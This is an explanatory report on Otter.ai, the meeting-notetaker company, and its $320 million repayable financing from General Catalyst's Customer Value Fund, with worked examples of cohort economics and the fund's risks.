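# Otter.ai's $320 million financing from General Catalyst

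## Otter.ai and the ways a software company can raise money

Otter.ai is an American software company in Mountain View, California. It sells an AI notetaker that records or joins a meeting, transcribes it, and writes a summary and a list of tasks. In October 2026 it raised $320 million from the investment firm General Catalyst. Otter must repay the money, but it gave up no shares to get it. The appeal of those terms depends on how a subscription business earns and spends money.

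### From a phone app to a meeting bot

Sam Liang and Yun Fu founded the company in 2016 as AISense. According to a 2021 VentureBeat article, Liang had led the Google team behind the blue dot that marks a user's position on Google Maps, then started Alohar, a mobile company that Alibaba bought in 2013. Fu ran infrastructure at Alohar, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies. Liang says he got the idea for Otter because he had 30 to 40 meetings a week and struggled to remember what people had said in them.

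The first product, released in 2018, was a free phone app for consumers that transcribed speech as people talked. Voice assistants such as Siri already existed, but they respond to one person at a time. A meeting has several voices, which overlap and differ in accent, so the company built its speech model from scratch, as Liang explained in NVIDIA's podcast episode *Take Note*. The model works out who is speaking at each moment, a task called diarization, by making a distinct print of each person's voice. Versions for schools and teams followed, and the company took the name of its app.

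Otter's current notetaker requires very little work from its user. Once someone connects a Google or Microsoft calendar, the software searches it for links to Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams calls. When a call starts, a bot tries to join as a participant. Vosburg (2026), in *An Uninvited Guest*, tested this step at Carleton College and found that the bot announced itself, appeared in the list of participants and could not enter until the host let it in.

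During the call, Otter shows a live transcript with each speaker's name, and the bot saves any slides shown. Afterwards, Otter writes a summary, an outline and a list of action items, and it can send the transcript and summary to everyone who attended. Each action item links to the words it came from, so readers can check it. According to Contrary Research, users can also correct the transcript and have Otter rewrite the summary, or type a question and get an answer drawn from months of past meetings. Otter's product page, *Otter Meeting Agent*, now also offers a desktop app that records from the user's computer without a bot in the call.

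The bot also advertises the product, since everybody else on the call sees it. When the pandemic moved meetings onto Zoom, each user's notetaker introduced the product to a whole meeting, starting what Asplund's *Otter at $100M ARR* calls a "viral growth loop."

Much of the product is free up to a limit. In November 2026, Toolradar (2026), a site that tracks software prices, listed a free plan with 300 minutes of transcription a month, a Pro plan at $8.33 per user per month and a Business plan at $19.99, both billed annually. The Enterprise plan has a negotiated price, adds security controls and lets an organisation roll the software out to its whole staff. An enterprise customer is an organisation that buys under this kind of company contract, rather than an individual who signs up.

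### How large Otter is

Otter had 14 million registered users in December 2023, according to Contrary Research. The company announced more than 25 million in March 2025 (*Otter.ai Breaks $100M ARR Barrier and Transforms Business Meetings*) and more than 35 million a year later (*Otter.ai Appoints Kenny Scannell as Chief Revenue Officer to Accelerate Global Growth*). Dina (2026) reported over 40 million by the time of the General Catalyst deal (*Otter.ai raises $320M from General Catalyst for enterprise growth*). Otter therefore added roughly three-quarters of a million users a month for almost three years, which is steady growth, though it is slowing in percentage terms.

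These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The 40 million are people who have used Otter at some point, and the company publishes neither its monthly active users nor the rate at which customers leave, as 杨 (2026) pointed out in *会议记录工具Otter.ai获3.2亿美元新融资* on the Chinese news site DoNews. Otter's meeting count is no better a guide to recent use. Contrary Research reports that Otter had passed one billion transcribed meetings by February 2023, and Otter still gave the number as "more than 1 billion" in October 2026.

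The revenue figures are more reliable. Otter announced in March 2025 that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its active subscriptions, with fewer than 200 employees. Asplund, who writes for the research firm Sacra, had estimated ARR at $81 million three months earlier, so either it grew unusually fast that quarter or the estimate was low.

Revenue of $100 million a year from 25 million users is $4 per user. The Pro plan cost about $100 a year at the time, so one million Pro subscribers, or 4% of users, would have generated the full amount. The actual share of paying users was probably below 4%, since many customers pay for more expensive plans. Sriram (2026) reported in *Otter.ai raises $320 million in non-equity financing to expand enterprise business* that Liang declined to disclose the share to Reuters.

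Until 2026, Otter raised its money from investors who wanted shares. Sacra lists a first ("seed") round of $3 million in 2016, a Series A of $10 million in 2017 and $10 million from the Japanese mobile operator NTT Docomo in January 2020. The largest round was the $50 million Series B in February 2021. Its lead investor, Spectrum Equity (2021), noted that this sum included a $10 million convertible note, a loan that turns into shares, usually when the company next sells some.

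Published totals for Otter.ai's funding range from about $50 million to $73 million. Adding the $50 million Series B to the earlier $23 million gives $73 million, the figure in *AI-Powered Transcription Startup Otter Raises $50M* (2021). But VentureBeat reported a total of $23 million after Docomo's investment and just over $63 million after the Series B, an increase of only $40 million. The most likely explanation is that Docomo's investment was the convertible note and that the $50 million already includes it. This is an inference, but Contrary Research's figures also support it, since it gives $73 million as the total of three rounds that add up to $63 million.

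ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Otter.ai Raise?* reaches $70 million by leaving out the seed round and, it seems, counting Docomo's money twice. The $50 million in the DoNews report matches the Series B alone. So $63 million is the best figure. Even using the highest figure, General Catalyst's $320 million is more than four times what Otter had raised before.

Otter reached $100 million in ARR without selling shares again after its Series B, which suggests that its growth in those years cost little. A company spends almost nothing to win users who see its bot on a call and sign up on their own. Enterprise customers generally cost much more to win, because someone has to sell to them.

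### Why faster growth can burn more cash

Suppose a software company spends $1,200 on advertising and salespeople's time to win one customer. This is its customer acquisition cost. The customer pays $60 a month, and $10 of that covers servers and support staff. The remaining $50 is gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. If the customer stays, the company recovers its $1,200 after 24 months.

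Because some customers leave, companies do this calculation for a cohort, which is all the customers won in one period, usually a month or a quarter. For example, a cohort of 100 customers might cost $120,000 to win and lose 2% of its remaining customers each month. That 2% is the churn, the share of customers (or of their revenue) lost in a period. A customer's lifetime value is the total gross profit the company expects from the customer before they leave. It equals the monthly gross profit divided by the monthly churn, which here is $50 divided by 0.02, or $2,500.

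The payback period is the time a cohort's gross profit takes to cover the cost of acquiring it. For this cohort it is 33 months rather than 24, because fewer customers are left to pay each month. If churn rises to 4% a month, the lifetime value drops to $1,250 and payback takes 79 months. At 5%, the lifetime value is $1,000, which is less than the cost of acquiring a customer, so the cohort never pays back.

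Ignoring churn, we can compare two companies that both sell to this $1,200 customer. One wins 10 new customers every month. The other wins 10 in the first month, then 10% more each month than the month before.

| | Steady company: cash gained or lost that month | Steady company: total so far | Growing company: cash gained or lost that month | Growing company: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | −$6,000 | −$105,000 | −$23,500 | −$199,000 |
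| Month 24 | $0 | −$138,000 | −$63,200 | −$695,000 |
| Month 36 | +$6,000 | −$99,000 | −$187,700 | −$2,124,000 |

After three years the growing company has about 3,000 customers and the steady one has 360. Each customer is equally profitable, but the growing company is more than $2 million down and losing more each month, because it pays for a new customer at once and gets the money back $50 at a time. By the time last year's customers have repaid their cost, it is paying for a much larger group of new ones. With these numbers, a company whose count of new customers grows by more than 4.3% a month (about 67% a year) will spend more than it takes in for as long as it keeps up that pace.

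*The Unbundling of "Growth" Equity*, an essay in which General Catalyst argues for its own kind of financing, starts from this point and calls the initial outlay on each customer a cash "trough". The firm has a commercial interest in the argument, but the arithmetic is correct if customers stay. A company with ruinous churn also loses cash while it grows, and for the first year or two its accounts can look much like those of a healthy company. An outsider could tell the two apart only from the record of their customer cohorts.

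### Shares, bank loans and loans against revenue

A company in the trough has to get cash from somewhere. Suppose it needs $1.2 million for a campaign that should win 1,000 customers, but the campaign wins only 500.

It could sell shares, say 10% of the company for the $1.2 million. After the bad campaign, it has nothing to repay, and the new shareholders bear their part of the loss. But the next investors will probably value the company at less, so the founders will have to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount. Venture investors also commonly have the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company.

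Selling shares is most expensive, though, when the company succeeds. If the company is later worth $100 million, the 10% it sold to pay for a single marketing campaign is worth $10 million. Issuing shares also reduces the existing owners' percentage, which is called dilution, so money raised without issuing shares is called non-dilutive financing. General Catalyst claims that most founders own less than 20% of their company by the time it goes public, whereas Microsoft's founders still owned almost 80%. It cites no source for this, and founders also give up shares to pay for engineers and offices, so the comparison is weaker evidence about sales budgets than the essay implies.

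A bank loan lets the owners keep all their shares. Borrowing $1.2 million at 10% interest over three years costs about $38,700 a month. A thousand customers bring in $50,000 of gross profit a month, which covers the payment, and the total interest of $194,000 is far less than the value of a tenth of a successful company. Five hundred customers bring in only $25,000, so the company must find the other $13,700 elsewhere every month. If it can't, the lender may be able to seize its assets or push it into bankruptcy. General Catalyst objects to funding marketing with debt because customers pay back the spending at a variable rate, while the loan must be repaid on fixed dates. The objection seems right here. Even a successful campaign can cause difficulty, since the first instalments may fall due before most of the customers have arrived.

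The third common source is a loan repaid from total revenue. The lender advances the $1.2 million and takes, for instance, 5% of the company's revenue until it has collected $1.5 million. If revenue falls, the payments fall too, which makes default much less likely. General Catalyst groups these loans with bank debt as money due on a fixed schedule, which is unfair to loans of this design.

These loans have a different weakness, which is that the lender collects from all the company's customers, including those it won years before the loan. Suppose the company already had revenue of $10 million a year and the campaign brought in only half the customers it expected. The lender would receive the last payment only one month late, in month 35 instead of month 34, and the company would still pay the full $1.5 million.

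With either kind of loan, the company bears the loss when its marketing fails. Selling shares moves part of that loss to investors, who in return get a stake in all of the company's future business. General Catalyst presents its Customer Value Fund, the source of Otter's $320 million, as a way for a company to avoid both bearing that loss and giving up ownership.

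## What Otter and General Catalyst announced

Otter said in a press release on 20 October 2026 that it had closed $320 million of "growth financing" from the Customer Value Fund. It plans to spend the money on enterprise growth, its go-to-market strategy (how it finds and sells to customers), international expansion and product development. Liang explained some of the terms to Reuters.

Otter will repay the fund with interest as its sales and marketing spending generates revenue. "We do need to pay them back," Liang told Reuters, adding that the fund could provide more once Otter has spent the first sum.

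Product development is an odd item on the list, since the fund exists to pay for sales and marketing. General Catalyst's money would probably help indirectly, by covering salespeople and advertising so that Otter can spend more of its subscription income on engineers. TechCrunch's report, which the jobs site Simplify reprints in *Otter.ai*, describes two features that Otter is testing. One briefs users before a meeting, based on their earlier conversations, and the other answers their questions during the meeting.

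Liang called the deal "a powerful vote of confidence", in a statement that Dina quoted. The claim has some merit, because a fund that earns its return from marketing results has presumably studied Otter's customer cohorts, which outsiders can't see, before lending the money. But the fund can do well if new customers pay for a few years, whereas a shareholder needs the whole company to become more valuable. So the deal is better evidence about Otter's recent customers than about its long-term worth.

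### Why "raises $320M" misleads

Otter must repay the $320 million, and the deal gave investors no shares and set no value for the company. The word "raises" in headlines can mislead readers on all three points, because in news about young technology companies it usually means that a company sold shares. The Reuters headline added "in non-equity financing". The TechCrunch and The Next Web headlines had no such qualifier, though TechCrunch's first sentence explained that the fund takes no equity. Of the three reports, only Reuters says that Otter has to pay the money back.

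Suppose investors had instead bought $320 million of new shares in Otter at a pre-deal valuation of $1 billion, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. They would have owned 24% of a company worth $1.32 billion, and Otter would have owed them nothing. Under the actual deal, the existing owners keep their whole stake, but once Otter has used all the money, it will have taken on an obligation more than three times its last disclosed annual recurring revenue.

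Published funding totals add to the confusion because they can mix money that a company owes with money that it doesn't. Simplify lists Otter's latest stage as "Debt Financing" but puts its total funding at $393 million, which is the new $320 million plus the $73 million that some sources give for its earlier rounds. Companies also report totals this way. The AI video company Mirage (2026) said that $75 million from the same fund brought its total funding to more than $175 million.

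Some deals combine equity with non-dilutive financing. Heidi, whose software writes up doctors' consultations, announced $340 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $900 million. Dina (2026), in *Heidi raises $340m at a $900m valuation*, reported that only $100 million was equity and the rest was non-dilutive money from General Catalyst. Otter's deal had no equity portion, so Otter and General Catalyst did not have to agree on what the company is worth.

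### Liang's plan for 2027

Liang told Reuters that Otter will double or triple its sales and marketing budget and expand its small sales team. He aims to at least double enterprise revenue in 2027 and hopes to triple it. He said enterprise is Otter's fastest-growing segment.

Otter doesn't publish its sales and marketing budget, but the size of the financing gives some idea of how long the money might last. Spending $320 million in two years would take $160 million a year. If that were triple the present budget, Otter would already be spending $53 million a year, more than half of its last disclosed ARR, which seems too high for a company that grew mainly through its own users. If the present budget is $20 million, tripling it gives $60 million, and the $320 million would last more than five years even if the fund paid for everything. So Otter will probably spend the money over several years,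 and the further sum that Liang mentioned may be a long way off.

The revenue target is hard to judge because Liang declined to say how much enterprise revenue Otter has. Doubling it within a year means adding as much enterprise business in 2027 as Otter has built up so far, plus replacing any it loses. That could be quite achievable from a small base. If enterprise contracts bring in $20 million of a $100 million total, doubling them increases the company's revenue by 20%, compared with 50% if they bring in $50 million.

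An outside estimate supports the smaller base. Asplund estimated that about 3% of Otter's 25 million users paid in 2025, which would be 750,000 people paying an average of $133 a year. That average is much closer to the price of the Pro plan than to the Business plan's price of about $240, so most paying users were probably individuals on Pro, the cheapest paid plan.

Otter is also still building its sales organisation. In July 2026 it advertised for a *Senior GTM Engineer* (2026) to connect the software that its sales and marketing staff use. Otter wrote in the advertisement that it had built its customer database and data systems for people who sign up on their own, not for a sales team that approaches buyers, and called the job a "founding operational role". Simplify shows no growth in Otter's headcount over the past year. Otter does have new managers, including Kenny Scannell, its chief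 revenue officer since early 2026, and Alex Gay, a marketing chief recently hired from the software company Superhuman. Even so, Otter may need much of 2027 just to hire and train people, and large organisations often take months to sign a contract. Doubling enterprise revenue looks possible on this timetable, but tripling it looks unlikely unless the base is very small.

Otter will also market more heavily abroad. Its biggest market is the United States, followed by Canada, Britain and India, according to Sriram. Many people in all four countries hold business meetings in English, the language Otter started with. Otter now also supports Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, but no country where those languages dominate is among its top four markets. Otter can reuse its existing product and sales material if it stays with English. Selling in Japan or Germany would require local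 salespeople, and Otter has less sales history there for estimating the cost of winning a customer.

### Users at 86% of the Fortune 500

Otter says that teams at more than 86% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use its product. That is about 430 companies. In April 2026, it wrote in *Otter.ai Evolves from AI Notetaker to Create $100B Enterprise Conversational Knowledge Engine* that "86% of Fortune 500 companies" were "already using Otter".

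Liang told Reuters that these companies have Otter users, mostly because employees adopted the product without prompting from Otter, and that he wants to convert the companies into paying customers. The 86% therefore includes companies that don't pay Otter. Otter hasn't said how many users a company needs to be counted, or whether those users must have used the product recently.

A very large company can meet a loose standard, such as having at least one user, almost by accident. If one in 5,000 employees had signed up for Otter at random, a company with 10,000 employees would have two users on average and an 86% chance of having at least one. So 86% of companies that size could have a user even if almost none of their employees used Otter. Real sign-ups aren't random, since people who see the bot in a meeting may try it themselves, so Otter's true reach in these companies is probably greater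 than in this example.

The percentage also barely changed between April and October, although Otter's count of registered users rose from more than 35 million to more than 40 million. It does show that Otter's salespeople have someone to call at most large American companies. That is an advantage over a rival starting with no contacts, but contacts alone bring in no revenue.

### The $1.5 billion return

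Otter also says it has generated more than $1.5 billion in "customer return on investment" by saving people time. Return on investment normally means a gain relative to its cost, but Otter uses the phrase for a dollar total.

Sriram reported two sources for the number. Otter surveyed its users and found that paying customers regain at least four hours a week, and a large asset manager calculated that every dollar it spent on Otter returned at least ten. Neither source is strong. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and paying customers have some reason to think well of it. The asset manager is a single firm in a high-salary industry, where an hour saved is worth more than at most of Otter's customers.

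Otter's own figures are also inconsistent. In October 2025 it said that its average enterprise customer saves the work of one full-time employee for every 20 users. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is two hours per user, half of what the surveys found. Raptor Group's *Otter.ai aims for complete meeting transformation by launching next-gen enterprise suite*, which contains the full announcement, values each full-time job at $125,000 a year, so a customer with 1,000 users saves the work of 50 employees and more than $6 million a year. Otter attributed these estimates to its customers' calculations. The gap may exist because company-wide contracts cover many people who seldom use the product, while survey respondents tend to be keen users.

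Otter hasn't published its method for calculating the $1.5 billion, but one guess is that it multiplied its revenue by ten, the asset manager's ratio. Ten times its ARR of $100 million is $1 billion a year, which matches the headline of the October 2025 release, *Having Generated $1 Billion+ Annual ROI for Customers*. Simply multiplying out the survey result would give far more than $1.5 billion. Four hours is a tenth of a working week, worth $12,500 a year at Otter's value for a job, or $9.4 billion a year across 750,000 paying users. If Otter did use the ratio, the figure adds no evidence that customers benefit beyond the one analysis behind the ratio.

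It is also unclear what period the return covers. Otter called the $1 billion return "annual" in the October 2025 headline, but not in the text below it or in that December's *Otter.ai Caps Transformational 2025 with $100M ARR Milestone*. Otter put the return at "more than $1.5 billion" in its April 2026 release and repeated that number in October. If customers gained $1 billion a year, a running total should have grown by about $500 million between April and October.

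Even if the $1.5 billion figure were accurate, it would be little help in predicting repayment, because Otter will repay General Catalyst out of what customers pay for the product. A company that saves its staff two hours a week still pays them the same salaries, so the saving turns into cash only if the company employs fewer people or gets more work done. The figure is useful mainly for selling the product, and a finance department considering a large contract will probably want to do its own calculations.

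### What the companies did not disclose

Otter and General Catalyst have not disclosed the interest rate or whether there is a cap on what the fund can collect. With the full $320 million outstanding, each percentage point of interest would cost Otter $3.2 million a year, so a rate of 18% would cost it $32 million a year more than a rate of 8%.

They also haven't said what share of Otter's sales and marketing spending the fund will cover. If it pays 80% of each campaign, the $320 million will support $400 million of spending, and Otter will pay the other $80 million. If it pays half, Otter will have to match the full $320 million. Nor have they disclosed the payment schedule or whether Otter received the money all at once or will draw it in stages. Without these terms, outsiders can't work out how much of the risk of a failed campaign has moved from Otter to the fund.

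Otter has also not disclosed its enterprise revenue, the share of its users who pay, its monthly active users or its churn. It told TechCrunch that it was "approaching new milestones" in revenue but did not update the $100 million figure it announced in March 2025. No newer figure has appeared since the deal. *Otter.ai’s CEO grew up with rationed food in China* (Royle, 2026), a profile Fortune published on 15 November, still put Otter's revenue at $100 million a year.

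That is a long time for a growing company to repeat the same figure. By Asplund's estimates, Otter added $19 million of ARR in the first quarter of 2025. At that pace, it would have passed $200 million by the end of September 2026 and, since it is seeking enterprise customers, would have had good reason to announce it. Growth has probably slowed, unless Asplund's estimate for the end of 2024 was too low.

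A stock market listing would settle many of these questions, because companies must publish audited accounts and describe their important debts before selling shares to the public. Liang told Reuters that Otter plans to list eventually, but he gave no date and said it wants more enterprise revenue first. The new money may make a listing less urgent. In September 2026 Motive, which sells software for managing vehicle fleets, took $1.3 billion from General Catalyst and withdrew its filing for a New York listing, according to Dina (2026), in *Motive IPO filing withdrawn after $1.3bn financing*. Motive had more than $600 million in ARR, six times the last figure Otter disclosed, and was growing by 30% a year.

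## How the Customer Value Fund pays for sales and marketing

Otter's contract is private, but General Catalyst has explained the fund's general principle in an essay. In a 2023 blog post, *Customer Value SaaS Financing*, the software entrepreneur David Cummings tried to work out the terms from the essay alone and guessed that the fund would collect twice its money over five to seven years. Pranav Singhvi, who co-heads the fund, replied with corrections in a comment under the post, and that comment is the most precise description of how the fund works.

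### From the advance to the last payment

The company sets its sales and marketing budget for a month or a quarter, and the fund advances up to 80% of it. The company pays the rest and spends the money as it normally would, on advertising and salespeople.

The company then tracks what that period's cohort pays. The fund collects from the cohort's gross profit until it reaches a cap, which Singhvi says the fund bases on the cohort's gross margin. After that, the company keeps whatever the remaining customers pay. If too many customers leave before the fund reaches the cap, the fund takes the loss.

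In the next period, the fund makes a new advance for a new cohort, with a new cap. A friend told Cummings that the fund in effect makes a new loan every month, with a target interest rate of 12–14% and repayment in 12 to 18 months. But Singhvi wrote in his comment that the fund has no fixed timeline for repayment, and that the companies it works with take 9 to 40 months to recover their marketing costs. He gave no interest rate.

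General Catalyst compares the arrangement to a loan against a shop's inventory. It argues that an established company can predict within a range what $10 million of marketing will bring back in two or three years, whereas $10 million spent on engineers might produce nothing or billions. The fund is riskier than the comparison suggests, because a lender can seize and sell unsold stock, while the fund has nothing to seize when a customer cancels. Its main protection is its forecast of how long customers will stay.

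### An invented $10 million campaign

In an example with invented numbers, a company spends $10 million on one campaign, and the fund advances $8 million of it. The new customers bring in $0.5 million of gross profit in the first month, which then shrinks as customers leave. The fund takes all the gross profit from these customers until it has earned 1% a month on its money, which compounds to 12.7% a year.

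To decide whether the advance is worthwhile, the fund has to value a stream of shrinking future payments. With a target return of 1% a month, $1.01 next month is worth $1 today. Call the first month's gross profit m, the monthly return i and the monthly churn c. The first payment is worth m/(1 + i) today, and each later payment is worth (1 − c)/(1 + i) times the one before it. Adding up the whole series gives a simple result:

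value of the cohort to the fund = m/(i + c)

At 2% churn, the cohort is worth $0.5 million divided by 0.03, or $16.7 million, which is about twice the advance. At 7% churn, it is worth $0.5 million divided by 0.08, or $6.25 million, so the fund should not have advanced $8 million. Above 5.25% churn, the fund earns less than its target, and above 6.25% it doesn't get its $8 million back.

| Monthly churn | Cohort's total gross profit | Fund collects | Fund reaches its cap | Fund's gain or loss | Company's gain or loss |
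|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $25.0M | $8.9M | Month 22 | +$0.9M | +$14.1M |
| 4% | $12.5M | $9.1M | Month 32 | +$1.1M | +$1.4M |
| 5% | $10.0M | $9.3M | Month 53 | +$1.3M | −$1.3M |
| 6% | $8.3M | $8.3M | Never | +$0.3M | −$2.0M |
| 7% | $7.1M | $7.1M | Never | −$0.9M | −$2.0M |

At 2% churn, the company puts in $2 million and eventually gets back $16.1 million, recovering its own money in month 29. If it had paid for the whole campaign itself, it would have recovered its $10 million in month 26 and ended up with $0.9 million more than it does with the fund, but it would have needed five times as much cash at the start.

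In the 5% row, the fund earns its full return while the company loses $1.3 million, because the fund collects first. A full return for the fund therefore doesn't prove that a campaign was good for the company.

The cash benefit is also smaller for a company that keeps campaigning. Suppose it repeats the $10 million campaign every month at 2% churn. At its lowest point, it would be down $51 million with the fund, in month 29, compared with $121 million without it, in month 26. The company would still have to find that $51 million elsewhere, because it pays a fifth of every campaign and gets nothing from each cohort for the first 21 months.

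It is unclear how the cap is defined. General Catalyst describes a "fixed amount", while Singhvi describes a maximum rate of return, which the table uses. Both give the same result if customers behave as expected, but the results differ if repayment is slow. At 5% churn, with the cap fixed at $8.9 million, the fund would finish collecting in month 43 instead of month 53, and the company would save about half a million dollars. Liang's statement that Otter will pay "interest" fits a rate of return better, though he may have been using the word loosely.

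### How far "never comes out of pocket" is true

General Catalyst says that a company "never comes out of pocket to pay GC back." According to Sriram, Liang said, "We do need to pay them back". These statements can both be true. When the marketing works, the company does pay General Catalyst back, but all the money comes from customers that the campaign won. In the example, the company pays $8.9 million at 2% churn. At 7% churn, it pays $7.1 million and owes nothing more.

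General Catalyst's version still leaves out the company's share of the campaign. General Catalyst also says it "owns the downside", which is only partly true in the example. At 7% churn the campaign loses $2.9 million. The fund put up 80% of the money but bears only $0.9 million of the loss, while the company bears $2 million, because the fund takes all the gross profit until it reaches its cap. If the fund instead took 80% of each month's gross profit, to match its share of the spending, it would lose $2.3 million and the company $0.6 million. Otter and General Catalyst haven't said what share of gross profit the fund will take.

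Who bears the loss from a failed campaign also depends on whether the contract keeps the cohorts separate. Suppose one of these campaigns has 2% churn and another has 7%. If the cohorts are separate, the fund's loss on the second wipes out almost all its gain on the first. If the fund can make up the shortfall from the good cohort, it gets its full return on both, and the company pays for the failed campaign with money it would otherwise keep. In its essay, General Catalyst says it is entitled only to the customer value that its own spending created, which suggests separate cohorts. But a contract could contain exceptions, and Lemonade is the only borrower whose terms are public.

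Money that goes to the fund also can't pay for the company's other expenses. In the example, a cohort contributes nothing to engineers' salaries or office rent for almost two years, so the company has to cover these with revenue from older customers. Otter already had $100 million of ARR from such customers before the deal. A younger company that financed all its marketing this way could win customers at a healthy rate and still struggle to make payroll.

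### The price compared with a bank loan

A bank may well charge less than the fund. General Catalyst acknowledges that debt "can be a cheaper source of capital" and says the fund costs more because it takes the risk that marketing fails.

Suppose a bank would lend the $8 million at 10% a year and accept the same pattern of payments. At 2% churn, the company would pay the bank about $8.7 million in total, roughly $160,000 less than it would pay the fund. At 7% churn, the company would still owe the bank the full $8 million plus interest, while the fund would write off almost $900,000 and forgo its interest. For a company with real doubt about whether its customers will stay, an extra $160,000 seems a fair price for that protection.

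If the fund's target were higher, at 17.3% a year, the company would pay $9.2 million, about $520,000 more than the bank would charge. A company with a long record of reliable cohorts would then probably do better with the bank, because $520,000 is a lot to pay for insurance against a failure it thinks unlikely.

A bank also has to be willing to lend, and the fund's biggest advantage for Otter may be that it provides money a bank wouldn't. According to Cummings, lenders that take a percentage of total revenue usually advance 20–33% of a company's annual revenue. For Otter, that would be $20 million to $33 million, at most about a tenth of what it got from General Catalyst. Such loans can also be expensive. In a hypothetical example from Cummings, a lender advances $1 million and collects $1.9 million over three years, or about 37% a year if it collects at the end of each year.

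### Which customers count

The fund's claim depends on knowing which customers a company gained by spending the fund's money, and companies often can't tell. Cummings pointed out that a sale may come from earlier spending, the brand or word of mouth. He expected the fund to resolve this by counting all new customers. Singhvi's reply is consistent with that, since it refers to the cohort acquired in a given month or quarter.

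Counting every new customer avoids arguments about which ones the campaign brought in, but it gives the fund a share of the income from customers who would have come anyway. If 40% of the cohort in the example would have signed up without the campaign, the campaign brought in only $0.3 million of gross profit in the first month. At 2% churn, the company's true gain falls from $14.1 million to $4.1 million. At 4%, the apparent gain of $1.4 million becomes a loss of $3.6 million. The fund collects the same amount as before at either churn rate.

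This is a serious issue for Otter because many of its users found the product by seeing the bot in someone else's meeting. If those users are counted in a cohort, Otter will be sharing income from customers who cost it nothing to win. It could avoid much of the problem by using the fund only for enterprise sales. Even then, Otter and General Catalyst would have to specify in the contract whether a company is a "new" customer if its employees have been using Otter for years, as is the case at most of the Fortune 500 companies that Liang wants to win.

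Timing is also a problem, because a salesperson who starts talking to a large company in January may not get a signature until September, so January's spending produces a customer in September's cohort. This hardly matters if the budget is the same every month, since each cohort gains about as much from earlier spending as it loses to later cohorts. But Otter plans to double or triple its budget, so its first cohorts will look poor because costs will rise months before the contracts arrive. Quarterly cohorts would help a little, but it would be better for the fund to expect slow repayment at first. Singhvi did say that the fund is largely unconcerned with how long a company takes to recover its costs, as long as the customers are worth enough in the end.

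### The temptation to overspend

Singhvi also wrote that in many cases "we encourage our companies to increase S&M [sales and marketing] spend". He argued that companies short of cash, or unwilling to sell more shares, pass up customers who would have been profitable. This is plausible, and at 2% churn the company in the example should spend more. But the fund earns a return on every dollar it advances, so it has a reason to favour large budgets even when they don't suit the company.

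Each extra dollar of marketing usually buys less than the one before, because a company goes after the easiest customers first. Suppose the company in the example has 4% churn and doubles its campaign to $20 million, but first-month gross profit rises only from $0.5 million to $0.85 million. The company goes from a $1.4 million gain to a $1.8 million loss, while the fund's gain rises from $1.1 million to $3.1 million. The average customer still looks acceptable, and the fund still reaches its cap, after 56 months, so the company has to look at the second $10 million separately to see the mistake.

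A company can also gamble with the fund's money. A campaign might have a 20% chance of producing the cohort with 2% churn and an 80% chance of winning no customers. It would lose $5 million on average, so no company should pay for it alone. But if the fund covers 80% of the cost, the company risks only $2 million and gains $1.2 million on average, while the fund loses $6.2 million. Requiring companies to pay at least a fifth of each campaign reduces the incentive to gamble but doesn't remove it.

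The fund's best defence is to choose companies with a long record of similar campaigns and to stop advancing money when the cohorts get worse. It may also seek a say in how a company is run. Dina reported that Singhvi joined Motive's board when the company took its $1.3 billion. A board member can question a wasteful campaign, but one from the fund may be slow to question a large one. Otter should therefore judge its spending by what the last few million dollars brought in, rather than by the fund's willingness to pay.

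### What went wrong at Clearco and Pipe

General Catalyst calls this kind of financing the first product it "invented and scaled". It may well have invented this particular design, but other firms were already selling non-dilutive financing to startups, and two of the best known ran into trouble.

Clearco, a Canadian lender that offered companies a way to raise money without issuing shares, grew quickly and won an investment from SoftBank's Vision Fund in 2021. According to Axios' *General Catalyst offers startups a new alternative*, it had expanded to the United States, Australia, Ireland and the Netherlands, but in 2023 it retreated to North America and a single product, after layoffs and management changes. It also had to refinance. It raised $60 million that autumn, partly by issuing shares to two investors in return for buying a loan it owed to Silicon Valley Bank.

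Pipe replaced its leadership in 2023 and gave up direct lending. Axios blamed the industry's difficulties on the rising cost of capital and on customers that were unstable startups. Rising interest rates hurt any lender that borrows the money it lends, because its borrowing costs go up while the advances it has already made still earn the old rate.

General Catalyst's fund is better protected against both risks. Its investors include a pension fund, which commits money for years, although General Catalyst's fund may also borrow. The fund also chooses larger companies. Axios reported that in 2024 its typical customer had annual revenue of $30 million to $750 million and spent between $2 million and $20 million a month on sales and marketing. Companies of that size have enough old customer cohorts to make a forecast useful.

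Lending to larger companies concentrates the fund's risk, however. A lender with thousands of small customers can survive many failures, but Motive alone has $1.3 billion from General Catalyst. A recession could also raise churn at the same time for many borrowers that sell software to other businesses. The fund began in about 2018 and has been through the pandemic and the rise in interest rates of 2022 and 2023, but it has not been through a long recession with nearly as much money at stake as it has now.

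### The fund's size and record

By 2024 General Catalyst had financed more than 40 companies this way, most of them outside its existing portfolio. Singhvi told Axios that the program was paying out "nine figures" a month, or at least $100 million, and managing "in the 10 figures", or at least $1 billion. The money came from a pool separate from the firm's venture funds.

The program has grown since then. Between 10 September and 20 October 2026, Motive, Heidi and Otter announced about $1.86 billion in non-dilutive financing from General Catalyst. That total includes only the $240 million of Heidi's round that Dina reported was not equity. It excludes the $450 million that Function, which sells blood tests by yearly subscription, took from General Catalyst in July. Dorbian (2026) reported that deal in *Health testing platform Function inks $450m from General Catalyst*. The money may have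 come from another of the firm's funds.

These sums are much larger than the size usually given for the fund. InforCapital's *General Catalyst Customer Value Fund*, a database entry updated in June 2026, lists it at $604 million, with four institutional investors. That is less than half of what Motive alone announced. Timing probably explains some of the gap, since companies draw the money over several years and the fund can lend repayments out again. General Catalyst has also raised more than one fund for this purpose, and other investors may have contributed alongside it. The $604 million is therefore best read as the size of one fund within a considerably larger program.

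InforCapital names CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, as one of the four investors and mentions a second fund as a successor. But CalPERS's disclosure for June 2025 lists only GC Customer Value Fund II, which dates from 2023. InforCapital may have attached the second fund's details to the first. If so, CalPERS's $280.5 million commitment is nearly half of the $604 million.

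The same disclosure is the best public evidence of the fund's performance. By 30 June 2025, CalPERS had paid in $144.4 million, and the value of its stake plus the cash it had received came to $169.8 million, or 1.18 times the money paid in. Its internal rate of return, an annual return that accounts for when money goes in and out, was 14.0% after fees and 17.3% before fees.

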